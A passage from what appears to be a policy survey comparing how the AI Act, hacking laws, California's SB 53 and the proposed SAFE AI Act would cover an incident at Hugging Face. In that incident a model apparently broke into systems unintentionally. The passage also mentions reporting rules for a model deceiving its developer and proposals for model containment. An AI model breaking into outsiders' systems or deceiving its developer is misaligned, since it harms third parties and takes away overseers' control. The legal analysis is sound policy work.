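| SAFE AI Act, if Congress passes it | Little | Little | Government tests the model first | Tests before internal use, and the maker is liable |

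The last column has the most gaps. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hacking laws generally require intent, so the victim of an unintended break-in is left to sue the maker for carelessness. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. But the incidents they must report are mostly those that involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might meet none of these conditions.

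Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to that incident by seeking new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the case, because it would have models tested before companies use them internally and make developers liable for unintended actions against outsiders. The liability rule formally regulates conduct, but by the survey's reasoning it would work as a rule for models, since a developer could avoid paying only by changing the model or the setting in which it runs. Most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.
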